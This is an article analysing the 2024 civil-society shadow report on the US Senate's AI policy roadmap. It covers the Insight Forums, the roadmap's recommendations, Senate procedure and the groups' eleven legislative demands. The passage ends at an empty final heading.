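# "Put the Public in the Driver's Seat": the 2024 shadow report on the US Senate's AI roadmap

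## The Senate's AI forums and the roadmap of May 2024

Thirteen advocacy and research groups, including Accountable Tech and AI Now, published a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*, on 20 May 2024. They were replying to the roadmap for artificial intelligence policy that four US senators had published on 15 May. The groups argued that a closed, industry-led process had produced a spending plan without binding rules, and they listed eleven areas in which they wanted Congress to pass enforceable law.

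### From announcement to roadmap

Chuck Schumer announced a framework for governing AI on 13 April 2023, according to *AI … Is Here To Stay* (2023), a note to clients from the law firm Arnold & Porter. Schumer, a New York Democrat, was then majority leader, who manages the Senate's agenda. The one definite rule in his press release, Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, was that companies would have to let independent experts test an AI system before releasing or updating it, and show users the results. Schumer meant to build four "guardrails" on that disclosure, named Who, Where, How and Protect, and he promised to develop a comprehensive legislative proposal.

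Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana joined him to form the AI Working Group. On 6 June Schumer, Young and colleagues (2023) wrote to the rest of the Senate to announce three briefings, for senators only. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a floor speech of 13 June, Schumer (2023) called that day's session the first all-senators briefing solely about AI. In a letter of 9 July, he announced that the second, a classified session with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, would be held the following Tuesday. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*, he told the Senate that the third, on where the technology was heading, would be on 26 July.

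On 21 June, between the first and second briefings, Schumer presented his principles at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, 2023). In the prepared text, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he called innovation the "north star" and then explained the letters of SAFE. Security covered foreign adversaries and lost jobs. Accountability covered harms such as racial bias in hiring, and payment for creators whose work others use. Foundations meant elections and democratic institutions. Explainability meant that users should be able to learn, in simple terms, why a system gave a particular answer, and Schumer wanted Congress to require this of companies. He did not repeat the April rule on independent testing before release.

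In the same speech he announced the Insight Forums, meetings between senators and invited experts. The AI Working Group held nine of them, on six days between 13 September and 6 December 2023. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) quotes Schumer saying in late November that legislation was "months, not days, not years" away, and reports Rounds saying after the last forum that it was time for the committees to step in. The roadmap followed five months later, in May 2024. By then Schumer no longer meant to wait for a single large bill. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that he told an AI exposition earlier that month that separate committees would turn the roadmap into legislation.

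### A closed round table

The first Insight Forum was closed to the press and the public. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* that twenty-two guests each had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choosing. More than sixty-five senators came to listen, but they could not ask questions. At an ordinary committee hearing, witnesses make opening statements in public and each senator then has about five minutes for questions.

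Some senators disliked the arrangement. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained in Michigan Public (2023) that her colleagues were there to sit and "ask no questions". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away and objected to the meeting's guest list and to its being held behind closed doors. Others were more positive. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, found the meeting helpful, though she did not see why it had to be private. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told reporters she had expected little and learned a lot.

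The later forums were smaller and looser, with fifteen to twenty-one guests at each. They usually lasted two or three hours, and the four senators moderated. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller that the format let participants speak more freely than at a hearing, although with sixteen guests and two hours, some felt rushed. The eighth forum, on long-term risks, began with Schumer asking seventeen guests to state, in thirty seconds or less, their probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence. Many fewer senators were attending by then. The tracker lists two besides the hosts at the eighth forum and five at the ninth.

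In the June speech, Schumer said he chose the format because AI was changing fast, Congress had little earlier law to build on, and even experts were unsure which questions legislators should ask. He argued that five-minute rounds of questions would not produce good policy before the technology had moved on. He wanted people who disagreed to argue with one another and do "years of work in a matter of months". In the roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group added that AI falls within no single committee's jurisdiction, and that the forums were meant to prompt an "unvarnished" discussion among people who too rarely talk to each other.

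These are fair arguments for a round table, but only the wish for candour supports keeping the public out. VentureBeat noted that Schumer had not mentioned that the forums would be closed when he described them to an audience earlier that summer. The closed sessions left a thin public record. Schumer's office released his opening remarks, and the roadmap's appendix names the participants, links to their written statements and summarises each forum in one paragraph. For anything else, outsiders had to rely on what participants chose to repeat.

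The format also suited questions on which everyone could agree. After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*). This settled little, since the guests disagreed about what that role should be. IBM's chief executive, for example, spoke against licensing AI systems, though other companies favoured it.

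Public hearings continued alongside the forums. In the week of the first forum, a Judiciary subcommittee, the Commerce Committee and the Homeland Security Committee each held a hearing on AI. Schumer promised to build on the committees' work by "supercharging the Senate's typical process" (Fortune, 2023).

### What the roadmap contains

The roadmap's full title is "Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence". It is 31 pages long. Sixteen of those pages contain recommendations, and most of the others contain the introduction, the participants' names and the forum summaries. The recommendations cover eight policy areas, one for each forum after the first.

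| Policy area | Forum (2023) | One of the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting U.S. innovation in AI | 24 October | Raise non-defense AI spending to at least $32 billion a year |
| AI and the workforce | 1 November | Legislation on training and retraining workers |
| High impact uses of AI | 1 November | Further work on a federal framework for self-driving vehicles |
| Elections and democracy | 8 November | Effective watermarks for AI-generated election content |
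| Privacy and liability | 8 November | A comprehensive federal data privacy law |
| Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 29 November | Possible rules on what the public must be told about AI systems |
| Safeguarding against AI risks | 6 December | A risk regime based on what AI systems are able to do |
| National security | 6 December | A framework for deciding when export controls should cover powerful AI systems |

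The spending goal comes first in the roadmap and is its most exact proposal. The senators took it from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018 and that delivered its final report in 2021. The commission had proposed spending $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025, and $32 billion in 2026 and every year after. One guest at the first forum asked for $32 billion, and according to the AI Working Group's summary, everyone at the second agreed that the government should spend at least what the commission recommended. The senators wanted to reach $32 billion a year "as soon as possible" and suggested emergency appropriations, which fall outside the ordinary annual budget, to close the gap.

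The roadmap lists twelve priorities for that money, including research across the federal science agencies, unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, chip design and manufacturing, and AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Another is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to give researchers publicly funded computing and data.

The roadmap lists defense spending separately, also in twelve entries, but gives no dollar figure for it, so the $32 billion was not meant to cover all the spending. The senators supported whatever funding the national security threats and opportunities required. Some entries are protective, such as work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats that AI could make worse. Others would extend the military's use of AI through trustworthy algorithms for autonomous platforms, a command-and-control network linking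 the armed services, more supercomputing inside the Defense Department, and better logistics.

The roadmap names six pending bills. The CREATE AI Act would authorise the NAIRR. The Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Grand Challenges Act serve as models for prize-style research programmes. The Small Business Technological Advancement Act would let small firms spend certain federally backed loans on software and cloud services. The Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure automation's effect on jobs. The roadmap cites the sixth, the four senators' own bill, only for a section that orders a study of gaps in financial regulation.

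As the senators describe them, none of the six would place a duty on a company that builds or uses AI. Bills that would do so were already before the Senate. Miller had recorded one by Brian Schatz and John Kennedy to make companies label AI-generated content, and another by Amy Klobuchar and three colleagues to ban deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates in political advertisements. The roadmap mentions neither, even though Schumer had said that same month that Klobuchar was almost ready to move on election rules. The senators warned that their list was not exhaustive, and they had limited it to areas of consensus. Young had explained at the outset that he was taking part so that Congress would not act "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require". Because the roadmap needed his signature as well as Schumer's, it was likely to be cautious about mandates.

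### What "consider" commits anyone to

The roadmap had no legal force. It was neither a bill nor a resolution, no committee voted on it, and the senators offered it as a set of ideas that "merit bipartisan consideration". Most of it addresses the committees of jurisdiction, the Senate committees with authority to draft and advance bills on a given subject. "Put the Public in the Driver's Seat" says that the roadmap "pledges" $32 billion, but the four senators had no power to pledge public funds and only encouraged the executive branch and the Appropriations Committee to work towards that sum.

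The roadmap was not binding, but the senators backed some measures more firmly than others. For the NAIRR, they endorsed a particular bill, calling for action "by passing the CREATE AI Act". They encouraged committees to "develop legislation" on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, so they wanted a law but left its content to others. They asked committees only to "consider legislation to ban" social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour. Their weakest request was to "consider whether there is a need for legislation" on the unauthorised use of a person's voice or likeness.

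Privacy is the main exception among the regulatory subjects, because the four senators explicitly supported a strong comprehensive law that would address data minimization (a rule that firms may collect and keep only the personal data a stated purpose requires). In April 2023 Schumer had said his framework would require testing before release, but in the roadmap the senators only ask committees to work out which circumstances would justify such a requirement.

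### How a bill reaches the Senate floor

Before any of this could become law, a committee would normally have to act. Its members may hold hearings before they review and amend a bill's text in a session called a markup. The markup ends when a majority votes to report the bill to the full chamber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2012). The bill then joins the Calendar of Business, which lists the measures eligible for consideration on the floor (Rybicki, *The Senate's Calendar of Business*, 2017).

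A bill that is eligible for floor consideration may still not be taken up. The Senate takes up a bill either by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, or by agreeing to a motion to proceed, which opponents can usually debate at length. The majority leader has priority in being called on to speak, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor*, only he or a senator acting for him can successfully propose what the chamber should consider. This is a matter of custom, since the rules technically allow any senator to make the motion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Calling Up Business on the Senate Floor*. The leader can also bypass a slow committee. Under Rule XIV, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) described it, an objection after a bill's second reading sends it straight to the calendar, and the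 majority leader is usually the one who uses this procedure.

Schumer could not make the Senate pass anything. Ending debate on a contested measure takes three-fifths of the senators, according to the guide to Senate procedure from THOMAS, the Library of Congress's legislative service. That is 60 votes in a full chamber. Schumer's majority had 51 senators in 2023 and 2024, and Republicans controlled the House.

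"Put the Public in the Driver's Seat" held Schumer responsible for the lack of AI law because he "determines how and when bills arrive to the floor". This was mostly right about the floor schedule, since he could keep a reported bill waiting indefinitely and could have brought one up without its committee's consent. But a bill that put new duties on AI companies would still have needed at least nine Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and then a majority in the House, which Schumer did not lead.

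## The shadow report's case against the Senate process

The thirteen groups wrote the shadow report in a shared Google Doc, gave it first to the news site Axios, and published it on the Monday after the roadmap came out. Nasser Eledroos, of the racial justice group Color of Change, told Hendrix (2024), in *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*, that the groups had concluded during the forums that the result would favour industry and that they should prepare a response. Cynthia Conti-Cook, of the Surveillance Resistance Lab, said the material came from conversations some of them had been having for up to ten years.

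The contributors range from privacy and civil rights groups to Friends of the Earth and a workers' research project at Princeton. Twenty-two organisations and eighteen individuals signed in support, among them the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Greenpeace USA and the linguist Emily Bender. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, one of the contributors, gave the same total when it described the release as the work of itself and 52 other organisations and advocates (EPIC, 2024). The true number of organisations is one lower, because Georgetown's privacy center signed under two versions of its name. The groups made other mistakes that suggest haste. They placed Senator Rounds in North Dakota, and they dated the start of the forums to 21 September 2023, which is when Miller first published the tracker they were using. These mistakes are harmless, but the same haste may explain some larger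 errors in the argument.

Much of the report is a reading list. Each subject has a short essay followed by a table headed "Mountains of Evidence", and the tables link to 206 resources in all. The racial justice table mixes academic papers, books and news investigations, with the oldest from 2010. The immigration table draws more on the coalition's own work, and Just Futures Law, a contributor to the report, is a named author of at least eleven entries. The groups chose the material to support a case for legislation, so it is not a neutral survey of the research.

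### A borrowed form

The term "shadow report" comes from the United Nations' monitoring of human rights treaties. *Producing Shadow Reports to the CEDAW Committee*, a guide for advocacy groups, explains the practice under the convention on discrimination against women (CEDAW). A government that has ratified the convention must report on its own progress within a year and then every four years. These reports often play down problems, so the committee of 23 independent experts that reviews them invites advocacy groups to send in their own. The experts use the groups' reports to question the government, then publish recommendations. The guide advises groups to follow the convention article by article, concentrate on a few issues and ask for specific action.

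AI Now, then an institute at New York University, had published a shadow report in 2019. *Confronting Black Boxes*, edited by Richardson (2019), gave a coalition's account of New York City's task force on automated decision systems, the software that government agencies use to make or guide decisions about people. The city council first considered a bill requiring agencies to publish the source code of such systems, but in December 2017 it dropped that requirement and created the task force instead. The task force held two public forums in the spring of 2019 and three community meetings later that year, but its website gave no information about the community meetings. The task force published its report in November 2019. Meredith Whittaker, an AI Now co-founder who had sat on the task force, complained in WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019) that nobody had needed a task force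 to write the report.

Whittaker signed the 2024 report as well, and Conti-Cook contributed to both. In each case, the critics thought a consultation had replaced binding rules and left a poor public record. But neither document is quite a shadow report by Richardson's own definition, which is a coalition's formal review of a government report. The 2019 coalition wrote before the city had published anything to review, and in 2024 the groups had the roadmap but chose not to review it. Congress also had no equivalent of the UN committee, which asks for such reports and puts the questions they contain to the government.

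### The argument

Accountable Tech, AI Now and other groups criticized each stage of the Senate process. Schumer held the forums in private, so the public could not see who was shaping policy. In their account, the loudest voices came from industry, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hoan Ton-That of the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Academics, unions and civil society groups attended but had little influence. The forums took up a year in which, they argued, Congress could have acted on existing bills and evidence. The senators then proposed $32 billion a year for research but did not commit to any regulation. The groups took the technology industry's praise for the roadmap as confirmation that it served the industry.

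"Put the Public in the Driver's Seat" says openly that it will not analyse the roadmap in depth. It calls it "futile to engage with the product of a process" that had catered to corporate interests, and offers its own agenda instead. This is a reasonable choice for advocates, but it means that the criticism rests mainly on how the senators worked, which the report sometimes describes carelessly. For example, it says that the conversation entirely left out AI's effects on the environment and on immigrants. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group listed immigration among the subjects of the fourth forum, and Miller recorded environmental risks as another.

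### Who was in the room

The groups wrote that 41% of participants in the nine forums were affiliated with the technology industry, citing the tracker that Miller kept for Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit news site. Miller counted 44 people from industry among the 108 who attended the first six forums, which is 41%. The tracker's text has no such count for all nine, so the figure probably leaves out the last three. Miller also counted fourteen academics at those six forums and nearly forty people from civil society, a category that included unions and think tanks such as the conservative Heritage Foundation. Industry was the largest single group, but civil society and academia together outnumbered it.

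The balance differed a good deal from one forum to another:

| Forum | Guests | Balance as Miller recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| First (opening) | 22 | About 60% from well-known technology companies |
| Third (workforce) | 15 | Five union leaders, four people from the technology industry, three academics, three from think tanks |
| Fourth (high impact uses) | 16 | Seven from industry, three academics, two from civil society, two consultants, two unclassified |
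| Ninth (national security) | 21 | Two civil society groups and one union, in a session heavy with technology and defense companies |

Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who attended the fourth forum, told Miller she was unhappy with the balance of the first and most visible forum but glad that later ones included more diverse voices.

Headcounts are a poor measure of influence, but the anecdotes support the groups' case. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller that Ton-That got a notable amount of speaking time. At the ninth, Schumer put the first few questions to Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the guests at the eighth forum who put the probability of catastrophe at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter.

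Eledroos told Hendrix that many of the organisations behind the shadow report never had a chance to be heard. The roadmap's appendix supports this. Of the shadow report's thirteen contributors, it lists only Color of Change, represented by its president, Rashad Robinson, at the sixth forum. The "Epic" listed at the fourth forum is a health software company, not the privacy group. The appendix lists none of the signatory organisations.

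The groups were wrong, however, to write that the forum on "high impact" uses included no critics of law enforcement technology. One guest, Surya Mattu, co-wrote "Machine Bias", a 2016 investigation of software that predicts who will commit crimes. The shadow report cites that investigation as evidence. Another guest, Cathy O'Neil, wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which is on the report's reading list. A labor leader also responded to Ton-That that facial recognition had been used to watch workers and identify protesters. The groups could fairly have said that no guest came from an organisation working mainly on policing.

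The shadow report also says that the national security forum had no critics of the technology used to police migrants. This is doubtful, because the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Brennan Center for Justice both had seats and argued in writing against exempting security agencies from AI safeguards. ACLU branches in Colorado and Northern California had co-written two of the publications on the shadow report's immigration list, although the ACLU's guest, Patrick Toomey, worked on national security more broadly.

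### The money

Accountable Tech, AI Now and others pointed to lobbying to explain industry's influence. They wrote that technology firms had "poured resources into the process", and that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had spent $64,154,433 the year before. That sum covers all of the four companies' federal lobbying, so it does not measure what they spent on the forums or on AI. A more relevant figure comes from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political spending. It found that the number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 460 in 2023, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*. But those organisations ranged from AARP, which represents older Americans, to the property site Zillow, and they did not all want the same thing.

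The groups also wrote that a "significant proportion of these funds" had gone to Schumer, who had taken more than $780,000 in campaign contributions from the sector. This confuses companies' lobbying budgets, which pay for lobbyists, with campaign contributions. Even if the $780,000 had come out of the $64 million, it would be only about 1.2% of the total. The groups took the donation figure from a report by the Revolving Door Project and Fight for the Future, which also signed the shadow report. They did not say which years the figure covers.

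"Put the Public in the Driver's Seat" also cites a 2022 New York Post finding that more than 80 former Schumer employees had used their time with him to get jobs working with companies such as Amazon and Google. Ties like these are a good reason to want the meetings held in public, but they do not show that anyone's money changed the roadmap.

### Was it a stalling tactic?

AI Now's two directors, Kak and West, said that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" by diverting the momentum for regulation into private meetings. Conti-Cook went further, telling Hendrix that companies had bought a crucial period in which Congress could have acted. The shadow report supports the charge with two timelines. One shows Schumer repeatedly calling for urgent legislation but ending with another framework. The other lists sixteen actions by regulators and governments in the meantime. Most are investigations,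 reports or executive guidance, which do not need a legislature. Only the European Union's AI Act is a new law, so it is the only fair comparison with Congress.

Schumer rejected the charge on the day the roadmap came out. "We're not kicking the ball down the road," he said at a press conference, as The Hill reported. He said the senators had always seen the committees as the next step, and he expected many of them to produce bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of the year. He also told reporters the working group meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees. At a round table with Senator Cory Booker that day, Amba Kak said she had found few legislative proposals in the roadmap and a lot of "send to committee to consider".

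Schumer's earlier statements support him only in part. In 2023 he described the forums as a way to speed up the committees' work, but in April of that year he also promised a comprehensive proposal. The committees also did not just wait for him. The Senate Rules Committee took up three bills on AI and elections on the day the roadmap appeared, and Roll Call reported that it sent all three to the full Senate.

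Eledroos made the better point about timing. In the interview, published on 26 May, he said that Schumer had just called the committee chairs together to urge them to advance AI bills, and asked why he could not have done so after the first forum. If the committees were always going to write the laws, they did not need to wait eight months for a roadmap that mostly asked them to consider legislation. So the forums probably delayed the committees' work. But the groups offered no evidence that companies had asked for the delay or that Schumer had intended it, and a law might not have passed even without the forums. Rumman Chowdhury, who had attended the first forum, told Roll Call that the senators were unlikely to have advanced specific legislation in an election year.

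### Reactions in May 2024

On 16 May, a few days before the shadow report came out, Tech Policy Press published twenty statements responding to the roadmap. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) described civil society's reaction as almost uniformly negative. Seven of the twenty statements came from groups that went on to write or sign the shadow report, so they are not independent support for it.

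Eight others came from people who had sat in the forums, and seven of them wanted stronger protections than the roadmap offered. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that a year of private meetings had produced a document without corporate accountability or protection for basic rights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Blueprint, thought the forums had been "skewed" but could still have led to something original. He complained that many participants had asked for broad research on AI in its social setting, but the senators had proposed narrow technical work. Damon Hewitt, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, compared the roadmap to a treadmill. These statements support the shadow report's case better than its figures on attendance and lobbying do, because the critics had taken part in the forums and the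 senators still left most of what they asked for to the committees.

The most common complaint was about civil rights. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. His count is right if it includes "biased", although the senators also wrote about disparate impact and antidiscrimination law. Overton suspected that the senators cared more about deepfake advertisements against politicians than about people losing jobs, homes or loans. Cody Venzke of the ACLU objected that the senators wanted more money for AI in defense and intelligence but would require almost no safeguards on surveillance or lethal force.

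Technology companies and their allies welcomed the roadmap. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, commended it and said the company would help put it into practice. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, liked that it avoided "scaremongering" and did not call for a single AI regulator. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, the only one of the eight forum guests who did not ask for stronger protections, thought it would help the United States avoid Europe's strict regulation, but wanted a national plan for adopting AI as well as developing it. This praise is weak evidence that the roadmap served industry, since a company can welcome a policy that is also good for the public. But O'Boyle and Omaar said they valued the roadmap partly for the regulation it left out.

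Not all supporters of light regulation were satisfied with the roadmap. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, liked the measures on talent and on measuring AI's economic effects. He objected to provisions aimed at "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", including possible new export controls and a secrecy regime modelled on the one for nuclear weapons, and wanted the attention to go to preserving innovation. Roll Call, by contrast, noted that the roadmap made no mention of extinction risks. The roadmap does not use the word "extinction", but its introduction refers to "potential doomsday scenarios". Paromita Shah of Just Futures Law, one of the four authors Hendrix interviewed, was also impatient with talk of existential threats, but she wanted the focus to be on civil rights and accountability. She said such talk had crowded out questions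 about what government agencies were buying and who oversaw them.

Some civil society groups praised parts of the roadmap. In *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act*, Public Citizen credited the senators with identifying the main issues but said they had endorsed few specific solutions. Access Now, a digital rights group, first commended the roadmap's support for a privacy law and for data minimization. The following week, in *U.S. lawmakers should govern AI to help people*, it called the roadmap "industry-friendly" and endorsed the shadow report.

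Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group whose president had attended the sixth forum, called the roadmap an important step towards bipartisan agreement but also stood "fully behind" the shadow report's criticism of an industry-centred process. It supported action on all eleven of the shadow report's issues and proposed a twelfth, openness, meaning open-source AI and the fair use of copyrighted material.

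## The eleven areas where the report asked for law

Accountable Tech, AI Now and others gave each of the eleven subjects a sentence in a summary list and a short essay, with the firmest proposals in the essays. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap touched on nearly all of these subjects, though it often addressed different aspects of them. The groups complained that only "a handful" appeared in the roadmap, and then only as matters for committees to consider.

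| Area | What the groups wanted | What the senators wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Racial justice | Counter bias, and give affected communities power over whether and how AI is used | Existing civil rights law should apply to AI; committees should explore how AI affects different groups |
| Immigration | Protect immigrants from AI surveillance | Consider improving the immigration system for skilled science and technology workers |
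| AI accountability | Make sure that systems are properly validated and tested | Companies should test their systems; committees should work out when to require it |
| Labor | Put workers in a decision-making position on AI | Consult workers and unions; develop legislation on retraining |
| Privacy | Enact and enforce data minimization | Support for a comprehensive privacy law that addresses data minimization |
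| Competition | Stop existing monopolies from dominating AI | Help startups compete; study laws that affect companies' ability to compete |
| Consumers | Protect people from biased, deceptive or unsafe products | Apply existing consumer law; consider liability standards and protections for children |
| Democracy | Safeguard democratic processes and public goods | Watermark AI-generated election content; fund local election security |
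| Industrial policy | Spend public money to serve the public | Raise non-defense AI spending to at least $32 billion a year |
| Poverty | Prevent AI from reducing opportunities for low-income people | Investigate AI in housing; nothing on eligibility for public benefits |
| Climate change | Keep AI's energy use and climate disinformation from undermining climate efforts | Survey data centers' energy use; address rising demand |

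The charge of omission is therefore too broad. The groups also wrote that the four senators had failed to commit to any regulatory guardrails, but the senators supported a privacy law outright. The recommendations do not, however, address the market power of large technology firms, the risks of AI in policing and immigration enforcement, or software that decides who gets public benefits. Gastfriend (2024), who directed the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was too generous in calling the roadmap a guide to "all major areas of AI policy".

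### Proof before use

The groups' most far-reaching proposal was a set of pre-deployment duties, which are legal requirements that a developer or user must meet before putting an AI system to use. Vendors and public authorities would have to show why a system is beneficial, and checks would continue after deployment. Communities would need ways to be consulted and to seek redress. The groups wanted evaluators to study a system's effects on society as well as its technical performance, because a company can document its engineering carefully and still sell something harmful. They did not trust independent audits to prevent this, because auditors who depend on their reputation with industry may soften their findings.

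The senators encouraged companies to test their systems and hold back any that could not meet industry standards, which lets industry set the standards and decide what to hold back. They were open to case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses "if necessary", but Frazier (2024) noted in *The Road to Regulating AI* that they never made clear what counts as a high-impact use. The senators were firmest about government purchasing. They believed that federal agencies must ensure appropriate testing of the AI they buy.

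The groups' rule would keep a system out of use until someone had justified it, while the senators' approach would let companies release it unless Congress found a reason to require more.

"Beneficial" is a demanding test, and the groups did not define it. In their statement on the roadmap, Kak and Myers West had asked companies only to show that products were safe before release. A program that ranks job applicants might be safe, accurate and useful to the employer without benefiting the applicants. Legislators would have to decide whose benefit counts and who judges the evidence. They would also have to specify which systems are covered, or a small firm selling scheduling software could face the same burden as a company releasing a powerful chatbot.

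### Data about customers and workers

The two sides came closest on privacy. The groups wanted a legally binding data minimization rule that would restrict what a company collects directly from its own users and limit the reuse of that data to train AI. An email provider, for example, could keep messages to deliver them but might not be allowed to train a model on them. The groups argued that such a rule would also help competition, because the largest firms have accumulated the most data. But it could hurt competition if established firms kept the models they had already trained and newcomers had to start under the stricter rule.

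The senators wanted their privacy law to address data minimization too, along with security, consent, consumer rights and data brokers. Maya Wiley, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, saw elements of a pending privacy bill in this and told Miller and Hendrix it was a positive sign. The senators were more cautious about training data. They asked committees to explore ways to reduce the personal information in AI systems, including incentives for privacy-enhancing technology, and to evaluate whether developers should have to be open about their data sets. These requests would not stop a company from reusing data it already held.

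The groups did not think an ordinary privacy law would protect workers enough. Consumer laws give individuals some control over their data, but an employer knows far more about its staff than they know about its software. The groups therefore wanted federal law to give workers information about the AI their employer uses, access to the data it collects on them, and a right to use that data collectively to organise and negotiate. Drivers, for instance, could then pool their records to work out how an algorithm sets their pay. As examples of harm, the groups cited hiring tools that track eye movement, which can screen out blind applicants, and monitoring software that can penalise a diabetic worker for taking breaks to check blood sugar.

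The senators focused on retraining, which the groups thought overlooked how AI was already changing jobs. They also encouraged companies to consult unions and other "stakeholders", without saying how. The closest they came to the groups' demand was asking committees to review what federal agencies must tell their own employees about AI at work, so private employers would have no new duties.

The blogger thezvi argued in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* that duties to consult usually change nothing but occasionally become serious obstacles, as they did under the National Environmental Policy Act. This objection applies to both versions. The groups would probably have accepted some obstruction, since they wanted communities to have the power to slow or stop harmful uses. They did not say how a community would exercise that power or when a company could appeal.

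### The cloud and its owners

Most AI developers rent computing power from cloud companies, some of which also build or finance AI models. The groups saw this as a conflict of interest. They wanted Congress to treat cloud computing as essential infrastructure and to separate its ownership from control of the AI technologies that depend on it, which would stop cloud companies from using their control of computing power to favour their own models or those of their partners. The groups also wanted to unwind existing partnerships, and wrote that dominant firms were using such deals to absorb or neutralise OpenAI and Anthropic.

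The shadow report gave this idea, one of its boldest, only half a sentence. The groups did not say whether a cloud company would have to sell its AI business or only run it separately, or who would replace the cloud companies as investors. Their other competition measures were more familiar. They wanted dominant platforms to treat all businesses fairly, let customers move their data elsewhere, and make their services work with those of rivals. Taylor Jo Isenberg, who led one of the contributing groups, repeated these measures in the Economic Security Project's *New Shadow Report Addresses Gaps in the Senate Roadmap for AI* (2024) and also called for more money for the agencies that enforce the law.

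The senators wanted to help startups and supported a report on federal laws that affect the ability of companies "of all sizes" to compete. But the only consolidation they named was in journalism, where they regretted the loss of local news. The groups were right that the roadmap left a large gap on this subject, and others noticed it independently. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, who praised much of the roadmap, wanted rules to stop dominant firms from favouring their own products.

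### Police, immigration officers and benefits offices

At the end of the immigration essay, the groups called for suspending AI in "policing and enforcement" until it could meet essential safeguards for the people affected. The essay argued that the Department of Homeland Security had adopted AI early and aggressively, and that the technology could soon influence decisions to deport people, separate families or grant citizenship. It added that the department pays for local police technology. Paromita Shah of Just Futures Law told Hendrix that, in her group's experience, agencies often redact their contracts with AI vendors to protect trade secrets, so outsiders cannot see what the government has bought.

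The roadmap does not address this. Where the senators mentioned law enforcement agencies, they asked for legislation to expand the agencies' use of data analytics to fight the trade in fentanyl and other drugs.

The senators came closer to the groups' position when they suggested banning social scoring and reviewing whether to ban or strictly limit other uses of AI. They presented social scoring as a Chinese practice at odds with American freedom, but the groups thought something similar was already happening in the United States. They described schools that label children "at risk" and then give up on them or involve the police, and opaque screening systems that sort people into "punitive social categories". A committee's definition of social scoring would determine whether a ban covered such practices.

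For people who depend on public benefits, the groups wanted any agency that uses AI to keep a non-AI way of doing the same job. They reported that people with disabilities had lost hours of home care, that states using automated eligibility systems had cut off millions of Medicaid recipients for procedural reasons, and that software had led to false accusations of fraud against food-aid recipients. An alternative matters most in cases like these because applicants cannot go to another provider. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had also included human fallback among its principles.

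The evidence justifies safeguards, but it does not support the groups' claim that the results for poor people are "universally devastating". Their reading list on poverty is mostly investigations and critiques of systems that caused harm, so it cannot show how often such systems fail or whether they make more mistakes than the caseworkers they replace.

The groups also left their position on bans unclear, since three of their essays would lead to different laws. In the essay on racial justice they wrote that "we cannot reform AI", which sounds like a case for a permanent ban. In the immigration essay they wanted a suspension that could end once safeguards were in place. In the poverty essay they wanted to forbid some high-risk uses and allow others under strict conditions.

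### Counting the energy

On climate, the senators encouraged the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, to include data centers in its voluntary surveys. The groups wanted to require technology companies to publish annual reports on the environmental impact of AI models and hardware over their whole life, covering energy use, electronic waste and pollution. They called this the minimum a company should do before advertising AI as a way to fight climate change.

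The groups and the senators wanted the figures for different purposes. The groups wanted to limit the spread of large-scale AI, and cited an International Energy Agency forecast that data centers' energy use would double in two years, to about as much as Japan's. The senators wanted to meet or reduce energy demand so that the United States could compete with China and keep energy costs down. A voluntary survey might be enough for planning power supplies, but the public would not learn from it which company's models used the most energy or what happened to old hardware.

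### Harms without a bill

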